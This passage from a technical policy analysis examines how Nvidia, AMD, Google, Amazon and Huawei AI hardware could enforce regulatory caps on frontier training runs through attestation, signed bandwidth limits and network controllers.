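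| SuperNIC joins the cluster | The switch demands a signed identity from the card | In part; InfiniBand checks a list, but the card reports its own identifier |
| Cluster reports to an outsider | A server compares the GPUs' signed reports with the declaration | In part; Fleet Intelligence checks the GPUs that customers enrol |
| Permission lapses | Every device slows down or stops | No |

The two checks that fully exist, which cover a GPU's own identity and firmware, are already in commercial use. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that Apple runs confidential inference on Nvidia GPUs in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service for AI requests. But Apple wants to protect its users' data and has no reason to hide GPUs from Nvidia.

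A single designer helps most with checks between neighbouring components, which make up most of the missing checks. Nvidia could issue certificates for all its products and test them together before shipping a rack. It also has unusual control over how manufacturers assemble the racks. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can build Rubin compute trays on automated lines, according to Chu and colleagues, whereas many manufacturers built Blackwell trays from boards they bought from Nvidia. Nvidia could have those three companies record which GPUs and SuperNICs left the factory in each tray, so that an inspector could later look for changes. Operators would have to update the record whenever they replaced a broken part.

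The chain weakens wherever another company signs a device's firmware, but how much depends on the device. If an operator uses another company's switches, the SuperNICs at both ends can still enforce the cap. Replacing the SuperNIC removes the cap, and the GPU probably couldn't detect the replacement. In a Vera Rubin tray, outgoing data passes through the CPU, so the CPU's firmware would have to check which card was about to send it.

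### What large customers buy

Nvidia doesn't publish the share of its GPUs that use its own scale-out network, and its networking revenue is a poor substitute because it includes the NVLink switches that come with every NVL72. Networking brought in $31 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It’s The ‘World’s Largest Networking Business’*. In the following quarter, Nvidia reported $14.8 billion from networking and $60.4 billion from computing, so networking made up about a fifth of its data-centre sales. On the February earnings call, Nvidia attributed the fiscal year's growth in networking mainly to the NVLink switches, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm.

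Spectrum-X probably connects a minority of Nvidia's GPUs, based on a rough count. Khashab and colleagues wrote in May that it connected more than a million GPUs in "tens of customer clusters". Nvidia's neocloud partners alone had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). A GB200 or GB300 rack draws 120–140 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts could power roughly 1.5 million GPUs, and hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, buy more than the neoclouds do. InfiniBand connects other Nvidia GPUs, but there is no comparable count for it.

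Sales by type of customer suggest that the two networks together have a share of around half. In the quarter that ended in July, hyperscalers spent $49 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products and everyone else spent $40 billion. If every hyperscaler used other companies' switches and everyone else used Nvidia's, Nvidia's share would be 45 per cent.

Actual clusters don't divide so neatly:

- **Colossus 1**, xAI's cluster in Memphis, uses Spectrum-X.
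- **Microsoft's first large GB300 cluster**, which it built for OpenAI in 2025 with more than 4,600 GPUs, uses InfiniBand.
- **Meta's Vera Rubin clusters** will probably use only switches of Meta's own design with Broadcom chips, in the view of Chu and colleagues.
- **Amazon's Vera Rubin racks** will come in at least one version with Amazon's own network cards.

The last two are analysts' forecasts from February, before the racks shipped. Chu and colleagues also use a hyperscaler's cluster with Arista switches as an example in their cost estimates, so they evidently consider that combination ordinary. Amazon matters most for enforcement, because its cards replace the SuperNIC and it is buying so many GPUs. According to FactSet's transcript, Amazon will add 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. However, many of its GB300 racks use Nvidia's cards instead of its own.

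xAI may also change its design. Chu and colleagues expect its Vera Rubin clusters to use copper cables with built-in signal-processing chips, even between the upper layers of switches. The optical splitters described in the previous section wouldn't work on those links.

### What an operator can replace

| Part of a Vera Rubin NVL72 cluster | Can the operator replace it? | Who does so |
|---|---|---|
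| GPU firmware | No | Nobody known |
| NVLink switches and controller | No | Nobody known |
| SuperNIC | Only with a special version of the rack | Amazon, in some racks |
| DPU | Yes, with a module of the same shape | Most hyperscalers |
| Scale-out switches | Yes | Meta, among others |
| Scheduler and management software | Yes | Most hyperscalers |

Nvidia's control is strongest inside the rack and, except at Amazon, extends to the network cards at the rack's edge. Operators can choose other suppliers for the rest of the system. A rule that required Nvidia products at every layer from GPU to scheduler would therefore exclude many of the largest clusters, including some of those most likely to train frontier models. Relying only on the GPU, the NVLink switches and the SuperNIC would cover most of them.

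That would be enough to cap traffic between pods. The SuperNIC can limit what leaves the rack no matter who made the next switch, and the NVLink controller can confirm how many GPUs are behind it. The operator's own DPU could deliver the policy if the SuperNIC checked the regulator's signature itself. The cap would still have to cover the DPU's north-south port. If the DPU isn't Nvidia's, that limit would have to go in the first switch or the uplink.

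Most of Nvidia's recent sales include NVLink switches that connect GPUs across a rack. Grace Blackwell systems, mainly GB200 and GB300 racks, made up about two thirds of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January. Nvidia also sells Rubin in eight-GPU servers, so a rule written only for NVL72 racks would push some buyers towards those servers.

### NVLink Fusion

NVLink Fusion, the programme that opens NVLink to other companies' chips, could extend Nvidia's control to accelerators it doesn't make. Nvidia describes two ways to take part. A company can connect its own accelerators to Nvidia's NVLink switches through an NVLink chip, or connect its own CPU directly to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia offers its SuperNICs, DPUs, scale-out switches and Mission Control software with either option.

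Amazon is the most important adopter so far. Nvidia says Amazon will use the technology for Trainium4, a future version of Amazon's own AI accelerator. An NVLink controller that required attestation could then block an unlicensed Trainium4 just as it would an unlicensed GPU, and a regulator could count both kinds of chip with one system.

The checks would be weaker for a Trainium4, because Amazon, not Nvidia, would presumably sign the chip's firmware. Nvidia could put an identity in the NVLink chip, which would prove that an accelerator was connected but not what it was running. The regulator would need Amazon to sign reports as well, so it would have to coordinate with two suppliers instead of one. Amazon could also keep its own network cards for traffic between racks.

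Connecting another company's CPU to Nvidia's GPUs could reduce Nvidia's control, because Nvidia's CPU is the device best placed to check the SuperNIC. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's chain would have to approve each combination of CPU and GPU separately.

### Nvidia's interests and its market power

Nvidia would be enforcing a rule against its own customers, many of which it has invested in. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies. It has also introduced a scheme that guarantees part of a neocloud's income in exchange for a share of rental revenue above that amount. Nvidia would therefore earn more when neoclouds in the scheme rented out more GPUs, while also using Fleet Intelligence to check non-US neoclouds.

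Nvidia's record on export controls adds to the doubt. *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, another company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned whether any violations were isolated or reflected wider problems at Nvidia. Nvidia acknowledged in its May proxy statement that it had no chief compliance officer. On 16 November, BIS announced a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries, so policing neoclouds now involves their tenants as well as the location of their chips.

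Nvidia has responded by creating a board committee. It announced on 17 November that its national security and trade compliance teams would report to the committee and to Kress, who has temporarily replaced Jensen Huang as chief executive. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. But it answers to shareholders, and its remit is export controls and national security policy, not limits on what customers train.

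A better safeguard would be to let Nvidia build the controls but give the regulator the keys that authorise exceptions. Nvidia also has less reason to protect a rule-breaking customer while its products are scarce, because it could sell the same racks to someone else. It expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028, the end of its 2028 fiscal year. If the shortage ended, Nvidia would have more reason to protect such a customer.

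The antitrust concern is tying, or making customers buy one product to get another. The analyst Yvette Schmitter told SiliconANGLE (2026) that companies "can’t buy GPUs without also buying the networking and software stack". This is literally false, since Meta can buy the racks and connect them with its own switches, but it is close to true inside an NVL72, where the buyer has to take Nvidia's NVLink switches with the GPUs. China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia didn't tie the two companies' products. In September 2025, the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of China's antitrust law.

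A training rule could make this worse by turning a commercial bundle into a legal requirement. If only an all-Nvidia cluster could get a licence, Broadcom and Arista would lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their switches. The regulator could avoid this by specifying what a device must do and approving any product that passes the same tests. For example, a device might have to sign its identity and obey a signed cap. This would take longer than working with Nvidia alone. The regulator could start with the SuperNIC, which has fewer alternatives to approve.

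### One set of keys

An attacker who obtained Nvidia's firmware-signing keys could write firmware without the limit, and every device that trusted those keys would accept it. In a mixed cluster, the attacker might need keys from several companies. Relying on one company also makes ordinary mistakes more serious, because a flaw in shared code could disable the checks at every step of the chain.

Nvidia could use a separate key for each product line, so that stealing the SuperNIC's key didn't compromise the GPU. A regulator might also require its own signature on any firmware that enforced the rule. But if Nvidia's firmware checked the second signature, someone with Nvidia's key could remove the check. The check would have to be in the part of the chip that runs before any replaceable firmware, which probably means new silicon for most products.

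Foreign governments worry instead that Nvidia or Washington would use the keys legitimately but against them. China's distrust does little to reduce the governance regime's direct coverage, because Chinese customers accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, and Nvidia's forecasts assume no further data-centre computing sales there. The larger gap is China's own accelerators, which would be outside the system altogether.

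Nvidia's sales for national AI projects in other countries, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in a year. Governments often back these projects because they don't want to depend on a foreign cloud company, and they may be just as reluctant to let a foreign supplier stop their GPUs. Some customers run air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to the internet, so Fleet Intelligence couldn't receive reports from them directly. An offline licence could work there. The host country could hold one of the two keys needed to change or withdraw it, although this would also let that country block enforcement against its own companies.

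### Clusters that never receive the update

Equipment already in use will lack any new check unless operators install it. Hopper GPUs can't prove their identity to Fleet Intelligence, and racks older than Vera Rubin don't have Astra. Much of what Nvidia sells is still from earlier generations. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter.

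Rapid growth helps because it makes old equipment a smaller part of the total each year. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its 2028 fiscal year, and it raised that forecast in November. If sales grew by 70 per cent every year and every new product had the check, equipment with the check would make up 1 − 1/1.7^*n* of all equipment ever sold, by value, after *n* years. That is 41 per cent after one year, 65 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. The share of computing power would rise faster, since newer chips provide more computing power for the same price.

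However, a single old cluster can be enough for a frontier run, with no Vera Rubin racks. At 40 per cent of full speed, 200,000 H100s, as many GPUs as Colossus 1 has, would complete the example run of 10^27 operations in just under five months.

Clusters that large are few and hard to hide. For these, a regulator could use controls that don't depend on Nvidia's firmware, such as sealed uplinks and network taps. Nvidia's contracts for new GPUs could also require customers to accept inspections of their old ones. Smaller old clusters are harder to deal with because there are many more of them, and their owners could combine several for one run using low-communication training.

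## Whether rival systems offer the same points of control

A rule that covered only Nvidia's equipment would push developers towards other accelerators. The main alternatives are AMD's Helios racks, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and, in China, Huawei's Ascend chips. A regulator would have to ask the same five questions about each. What connects the chips inside a rack or pod? What connects the pods? Does a separate controller sit between the host computer and the network? Who runs the management software? What can the hardware attest to? (Vendors use "pod" for all the chips on one scale-up network, even if nothing restricts the links to the outside.)

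Most rival systems have a counterpart to the controller that sets up NVLink. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared 11 scale-up networks in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* and found that most rely on a central manager to assign addresses, discover the wiring and set up routes. That manager could enforce a limit on how many chips may join. Nvidia's attestation is harder to match. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX cards and BlueField-3, and none of the four rivals appears to have published an equivalent list. Nvidia's attestation reports follow SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices prove their identity and which firmware they run, so other companies could adopt the same format.

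### AMD Helios

Helios is the closest match to an NVL72. It has 72 MI455X GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus six switch trays. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a front-end network for users and storage, a scale-up network inside the rack and a scale-out network between racks.

The scale-up network uses UALink over Ethernet, a version of an open standard that AMD and other companies developed as an alternative to NVLink. AMD's Fabric Manager software provisions the network, collects telemetry and recovers from faults. Customers can divide a rack into vPods, which work much like NVLink partitions. A regulator could cap the size of a vPod, but the operator would presumably run the software that sets the cap, as with Nvidia.

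AMD's Vulcano network cards connect Helios racks to each other, with up to three 800 Gb/s cards per GPU. Counting both directions, that is 0.6 TB/s per GPU, 50% more than in a Vera Rubin rack. ServeTheHome gives the speed inside the rack as 1.8 TB/s in each direction, so each GPU has six times as much bandwidth inside the rack as outside it. For Vera Rubin the ratio is 7.5 to 1 at the current NVLink speed of 3 TB/s per GPU, which Nvidia reduced from a target of 3.6 TB/s. A cluster of 100 Helios racks could have 21,600 of these cards to secure, compared with 14,400 SuperNICs in the Nvidia example.

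AMD also sells a DPU, called Salina, for the front-end network. BlueField Astra sets rules for Nvidia's SuperNICs, but AMD's networking overview doesn't describe Salina doing the same for the Vulcano cards. If Salina can't do this, a cloud company that rents out whole machines would need another way to keep its tenants from changing the cards' settings. The Vulcano cards are programmable, so AMD could probably add a bandwidth cap in software, but an operator could remove it just as easily unless the cards accepted only signed programs.

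The larger difference from Nvidia is the number of companies involved. AMD presents Helios as a design that server makers can build and hyperscalers can modify. HPE's Juniper division developed a scale-up switch for it with Broadcom, according to Converge Digest. A chain of checks from GPU to cluster might therefore need AMD's signature for the GPUs and network cards, and HPE's or Broadcom's for the switches. A hyperscaler could add parts of its own. The Next Web expects mass production to begin in the second quarter of 2027, so few clusters will use Helios before then.

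### What UALink and Ultra Ethernet specify

No single company can add a check to every part of a Helios cluster, so a common rule would have to be included in the open standards its suppliers share.

A UALink network can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, because each has a 10-bit address. A program called the Pod Controller manages the network, and the switches can divide it into Virtual Pods, whose accelerators can't communicate with any outside their own Virtual Pod. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) says that the standard doesn't specify communication or control between pods. A bandwidth cap between pods would therefore have to be specified in a different standard.

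UALink's security feature, UALinkSec, protects traffic from someone who has tampered with the cables or switches. On machines with confidential computing, it also protects a tenant's data from the cloud provider. The tenant configures it from a protected environment on the host computer. Kalyanasundharam describes encryption with optional integrity checks, which detect altered or replayed messages. Neustadter and van der Leest (2026), in *Securing UALink*, call encryption mandatory and authentication optional. Their company, Synopsys, sells a circuit design for the feature. Xu and colleagues list all UALink security as optional. These accounts probably differ because an operator can leave UALinkSec off but can't turn it on without encryption.

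Version 2.0, from April 2026, addresses a problem NVLink also has: switches can't add up gradients they can't read. When a tenant protects this kind of traffic, the switches must first authenticate themselves and attest to their state. Each switch then decrypts the incoming data, does the arithmetic and encrypts the result. The tenant doesn't have to trust the Pod Controller. The standard gives a regulator useful groundwork because it includes switch attestation and has the support of many companies. Because an attested switch handles readable gradients, a manufacturer could also, in principle, build a version that samples them.

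The first Helios racks may not have any of this. Tom's Hardware reports that they use UALink over Ethernet rather than UALink's own link layer, and AMD's slides at the Hot Chips conference label the links "IFoE", presumably for Infinity Fabric over Ethernet. Infinity Fabric is AMD's older interconnect, and Xu and colleagues found no public information about its security. A buyer who wanted UALinkSec would have to ask AMD whether the rack supports it.

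Ultra Ethernet, a separate set of specifications, adapts Ethernet for traffic between racks, and the Vulcano cards follow it. Synopsys' *How Ultra Ethernet and UALink Enable High-Performance, Scalable AI Networks* describes Ultra Ethernet's security as job-based and says it draws on the existing encryption protocols IPsec and PSP. If each job has its own keys, whoever issues them decides which machines can join it. This resembles the procedure that Petrie and Aarne proposed for forming a cluster. But the operator would normally issue the keys, and encryption doesn't slow the traffic between machines that have them.

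| Control | What the standards provide | What a rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a group | Virtual Pods that UALink switches enforce | A maximum that the operator can't raise |
| Admission | Attestation of switches that process protected data | Attestation of every accelerator before it gets a route |
| Membership of a job across racks | Job-based security in Ultra Ethernet | Keys that only an approved job receives |
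| Bandwidth between pods | Outside UALink's scope | A signed cap that every network card obeys |

Members of the standards bodies would have to agree to these additions. In 2025 the UALink Consortium's board included Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all of which the rule would bind, as well as China's Alibaba. Members might be reluctant to write restrictions on themselves, but they have added security before. Neustadter and van der Leest recall that UALink's designers at first left security to other layers, then added UALinkSec while still drafting version 1.0.

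A government could avoid part of this negotiation if the standard included attestation and signed caps as optional features. A law could then require operators to use them, and the consortium wouldn't have to make them compulsory for everyone. The new management specification would also help inspectors. According to StorageNewsletter, it gives UALink central control and management through established interfaces such as gNMI and Redfish. One inspection program could therefore read the settings of pods from several manufacturers. Google Cloud endorses the specification in UALink Consortium's *UALink 2.0 Statement of Support* (2026), though Google still uses its own links for TPUs.

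### Google's TPUs

Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU in April 2026. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t as a chip for large-scale pre-training and the TPU 8i as one for serving models and for training after pre-training. Both have direct chip-to-chip links, which Google calls the inter-chip interconnect (ICI).

A TPU 8t superpod connects 9,600 chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each edge connects back to the opposite one, so every chip has six neighbours. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. The torus therefore has no equivalent of the nine switch trays in an NVL72, which carry all its NVLink traffic and so offer a place to put a meter.

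In the TPU 8i pod, four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups. The full structure has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fibre to another without reading the data, so it could disconnect two groups completely but couldn't count bytes or hold traffic to a low rate. Google's software could restore the connection, so inspectors would need to unplug the fibres or seal the switch.

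A regulator also shouldn't exempt the TPU 8i just because Google markets it for serving. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both chips support the full range of AI work. At its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, a pod of 1,024 active chips has about four times the computing power of a Vera Rubin NVL72.

Google's Virgo network connects the superpods, and a separate network called Jupiter carries north-south traffic. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) reports that Virgo can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 superpods. Virgo has several independently controlled planes, so a cap would have to cover all of them. It would also have to cover Jupiter, which Google also uses to join sites for very large training runs. Google monitors the network at intervals of less than a millisecond, which should be enough to detect the bursts that training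 produces, but the records belong to Google.

### A training run that never leaves the superpod

Suppose a regulator put a bandwidth cap on every link between superpods. Google gives a superpod's peak speed as 121 × 10^18 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, as much as 48 Vera Rubin racks. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would perform:

121 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days

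That is about ten times what Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. The chips would exchange every gradient over ICI, so the cap would not slow this run. Developers may train at higher precision than 4-bit, which would reduce the total, but the conclusion would still hold. Xu and colleagues calculate that 7,925 of Google's previous TPUs could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days in 16-bit arithmetic, and a superpod has more chips than that.

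The superpod also removes the memory obstacle that Lucid Computing's design depends on. Training Lucid's example model takes about 480 TB of memory, and a superpod has about 2,070 TB, enough for four copies.

The cap would slow larger runs, but not by much. The example run of 10^27 operations would take three superpods about 80 days. If the cap cut off all communication between superpods, the developer could still complete the run on one superpod in about eight months. That is a threefold slowdown, far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart set as a target.

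Choosing a cap for a superpod is also difficult. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s was meant for one rack of 72 GPUs. With the same allowance per chip, 9,600 chips would get 16.7 GB/s. The 2 TB gradient of a trillion-weight model would take two minutes to send at that rate, or 1.2 seconds if the developer shrank it a hundredfold. Three superpods could then train together with almost no delay.

Keeping the cap at 125 MB/s for the whole superpod would severely restrict its use for serving customers but would still allow training on a single superpod. Llama 3.1 405B's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to roughly 62 TB and would load in less than six days. Transferring the finished weights of a trillion-weight model out of the superpod would take four and a half hours.

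A regulator would therefore have to limit the superpod itself. It could cap the computing power of any group of chips joined by fast links. If the cap were equal to one Vera Rubin NVL72, a group could have up to 200 TPU 8t chips. Google would have to divide each superpod into at least 48 parts, which the torus makes laborious. A simple way would be to divide it into 150 cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube has 96 links to its neighbours, and Google would have to cut or restrict 7,200 links in total.

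Optical switches might make this easier. Xu and colleagues note that Google's TPU v4 used reconfigurable connections to keep healthy chips in service after failures. If the TPU 8t has a similar arrangement, Google could separate the cubes by changing the switches' settings, and inspectors could watch the switches. Gupta and Mugazambi mention optical switches only for the TPU 8i.

The alternative is to allow whole superpods and license each as a training cluster. Some proposed thresholds would cover a superpod, depending on the arithmetic precision used. The highest threshold in *How to Catch a GPU* is 10^20 operations per second. One superpod exceeds this in 4-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it would probably reach only about a quarter of its 4-bit speed and fall below the threshold. A threshold in operations per second should therefore specify the precision.

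### Amazon's Trainium and Nitro

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, connects its chips with a scale-up network called NeuronLink. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* puts the largest current system at 144 chips. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's conference in December, says that Amazon plans to join up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips in one domain, each with ten times the performance of a Trainium3, and to release the chip in the second half of 2027. By those figures, the largest domain would have 80 times the computing power of today's largest. Amazon is heading towards the same problem as Google, although its pods will have fewer chips.

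It is less certain which company's network will connect the 1,152 chips. 智东西 reports that NeuronLink's bandwidth will double, which suggests that Amazon will use its own links, but Amazon also says it is designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion. A rule that relied on Nvidia's NVLink controller might therefore apply to some Trainium4 systems and not others.

Amazon's advantage for enforcement is Nitro, a set of cards and chips that handle networking, storage and security separately from the host computer's main processors. Amazon manages them, so a tenant with full control of the host still can't change their settings. Nitro does the same job as a DPU, and Amazon has used it across its cloud for years. The Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's own network interface, carries traffic between servers.

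Controls in Amazon's Nitro and EFA can cover more than one make of chip. In Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, lists Nitro's security and EFA among the reasons customers run Nvidia GPUs on AWS. Amazon also plans common racks that can hold either GPUs or Trainium4. A cap in Nitro or EFA could apply to both, whereas a cap in Nvidia's SuperNIC would miss Trainium and any GPU rack with Amazon's network cards. Amazon hasn't announced such a cap, and it would restrain customers more effectively than Amazon, whose own staff would set it.

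Amazon also showed a box at the conference that rearranges fibre connections without electricity. Software cannot change its connections, so inspectors could check the internal wiring once and seal the box. This would be more dependable than an optical switch, provided no fibres bypassed the box.

### When the operator makes the hardware

Google designs the TPU, its links and the networks between superpods, and runs them in its own data centres, where it also trains its Gemini models. Amazon has similar control over Trainium. In either case, a regulator could negotiate with one company instead of several, and that company could introduce a new check across its whole fleet without asking a supplier to change anything.

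However, the company can also remove the check. An operator of Nvidia GPUs who wants firmware without a limit must either break the signature check or get Nvidia to sign the firmware. Google could presumably write and sign new TPU firmware itself. A signed report from a TPU would prove at most that the chip was running software Google had approved. A regulator who suspects Google would get little use from such a report, although it is good evidence for a customer who trusts the company.

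Limits are easier to enforce when the companies rent their chips to others. SemiAnalysis names Anthropic as the first major outside customer for TPUs. Google could enforce a limit on such a customer just as an independent cloud company could with Nvidia's equipment. Xu and colleagues report that libtpunet, the software that configures ICI's addresses and routes, runs inside the user's job. A limit there would run alongside the customer's own code, so the optical switches or the Virgo network would be safer places for it.

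Both companies are also starting to sell hardware they used to keep for themselves. SemiAnalysis describes Google as a new competitor to Nvidia in selling chips, and *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) indicates that Amazon, whose chip-design unit is called Annapurna, is doing the same. If other companies run these chips in their own buildings, the manufacturer and the operator will again be different parties. Google could then refuse to sign firmware that its customer wanted. But inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and it isn't known how much of the management software Google would hand over.

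For clusters that Google and Amazon use themselves, a regulator would need evidence from equipment that the companies don't control. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the fibres between pods and place another supplier's taps on the storage network. Requiring the regulator's signature on new firmware would help here too, but inspectors would have to confirm that Google's or Amazon's chips checked for it.

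### Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei's systems have most of the same parts as Nvidia's. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system in which each node has eight Ascend 910 accelerators, four CPUs and seven switch chips. A scale-up network called UnifiedBus connects the processors. A second network carries traffic between accelerators in different systems, and a third connects each node to the rest of the data centre through Huawei's Qingtian card, a DPU. UnifiedBus, the second network and the Qingtian card correspond closely to Nvidia's NVLink, scale-out network and BlueField.

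Newer versions are far larger. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* gives 8,192 accelerators for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and 15,488 for the Atlas 960. A cap between SuperPoDs would therefore have the same weakness as one between Google's superpods. Even 8,192 chips as fast as the older Ascend 910C could train Llama 3.1 405B in about 172 days, calculated by Xu and colleagues' method.

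The boundary between SuperPoDs may also become harder to find. CloudMatrix384 has a separate network for traffic between SuperPoDs, mainly so that existing software works without changes. Its designers describe an alternative in which UnifiedBus carries traffic within and between SuperPoDs. Huawei also says that UnifiedBus can run over Ethernet. An inspector would have to check how each cluster was wired and couldn't assume that UnifiedBus traffic stayed inside a SuperPoD.

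The management software has several layers. According to Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025), a component called UnifiedBus Management configures the network. Another, UBS Engine, pools memory and DPUs across the system and has no single controlling node, so that it survives failures. Huawei has published UBS Engine and related services as open source. Because an operator could modify them, a limit would be better placed in the firmware or in UnifiedBus Management.

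Huawei has published the UnifiedBus specification too, and Xu and colleagues list security as an optional part of version 2.0. Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, built the first independent open implementation of two of the protocol's layers from the public text. Outsiders can therefore study how the protocol should work, but the circuits in Huawei's Ascend 950 remain closed. An inspector couldn't learn from the specification whether a particular chip followed it or had an undocumented way around a limit. Other Chinese manufacturers may also use the protocol. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* reports that the May 2026 revision explicitly supports accelerators from other companies.

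Equivalent controls may therefore be possible, but no US-led regime could order Huawei to use them. Washington can attach conditions to Nvidia's exports and act against the company if it breaks them, but it has little left to withhold from Huawei, which plans its systems around the chip-making processes available in mainland China. Huawei (2025) reports shipping more than 300 of its earlier Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs in 2025, to over 20 customers. A limit on Nvidia's products alone could make Huawei's more attractive to buyers in other countries.

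Beijing could order Huawei to build in a limit, perhaps as easily as Washington could order Nvidia to. The two governments could agree that each would impose the limit on its own manufacturers. Neither would have much reason to trust the other's signatures, so the agreement would still depend on inspections and on monitors that both sides could check.

### The five questions, by vendor

In the table, D marks what a company, a published specification or a technical survey documents. I marks an inference from that material.

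| Question | AMD Helios | Google TPU 8 | AWS Trainium | Huawei SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What joins chips inside the rack or pod? | D: UALink over Ethernet, 72 GPUs | D: direct ICI links, 9,600 chips (8t); ICI with optical switches, 1,024 active chips (8i) | D: NeuronLink, 144 chips; up to 1,152 planned. I: NeuronLink will join the larger group | D: UnifiedBus, 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 |
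| What joins pods? | D: Ethernet, through Vulcano cards | D: Virgo; Jupiter between sites | D: Amazon's own network, through EFA | D: a separate network in CloudMatrix384. I: possibly UnifiedBus itself in later systems |
| Is there a separate controller between host and network? | D: Salina DPU, for north-south traffic. I: it doesn't control the Vulcano cards | I: none that could serve as a control point; a limit would go in the switches | D: Nitro. I: it could cap traffic between servers | D: Qingtian DPU, for north-south traffic. I: it doesn't control traffic between accelerators |
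| Who runs the management software? | I: the operator, with AMD Fabric Manager | D: libtpunet runs in the user's job. I: Google runs the rest | I: Amazon | I: the operator, with software from Huawei |
| What can the system attest to? | D: UALink 2.0 covers some switches. I: Helios may not support it | D: no public information on ICI's security. I: any report would rest on Google's own signature | I: possibly the Nitro layer; unclear for Trainium | D: link security is optional. I: unclear for the chips |
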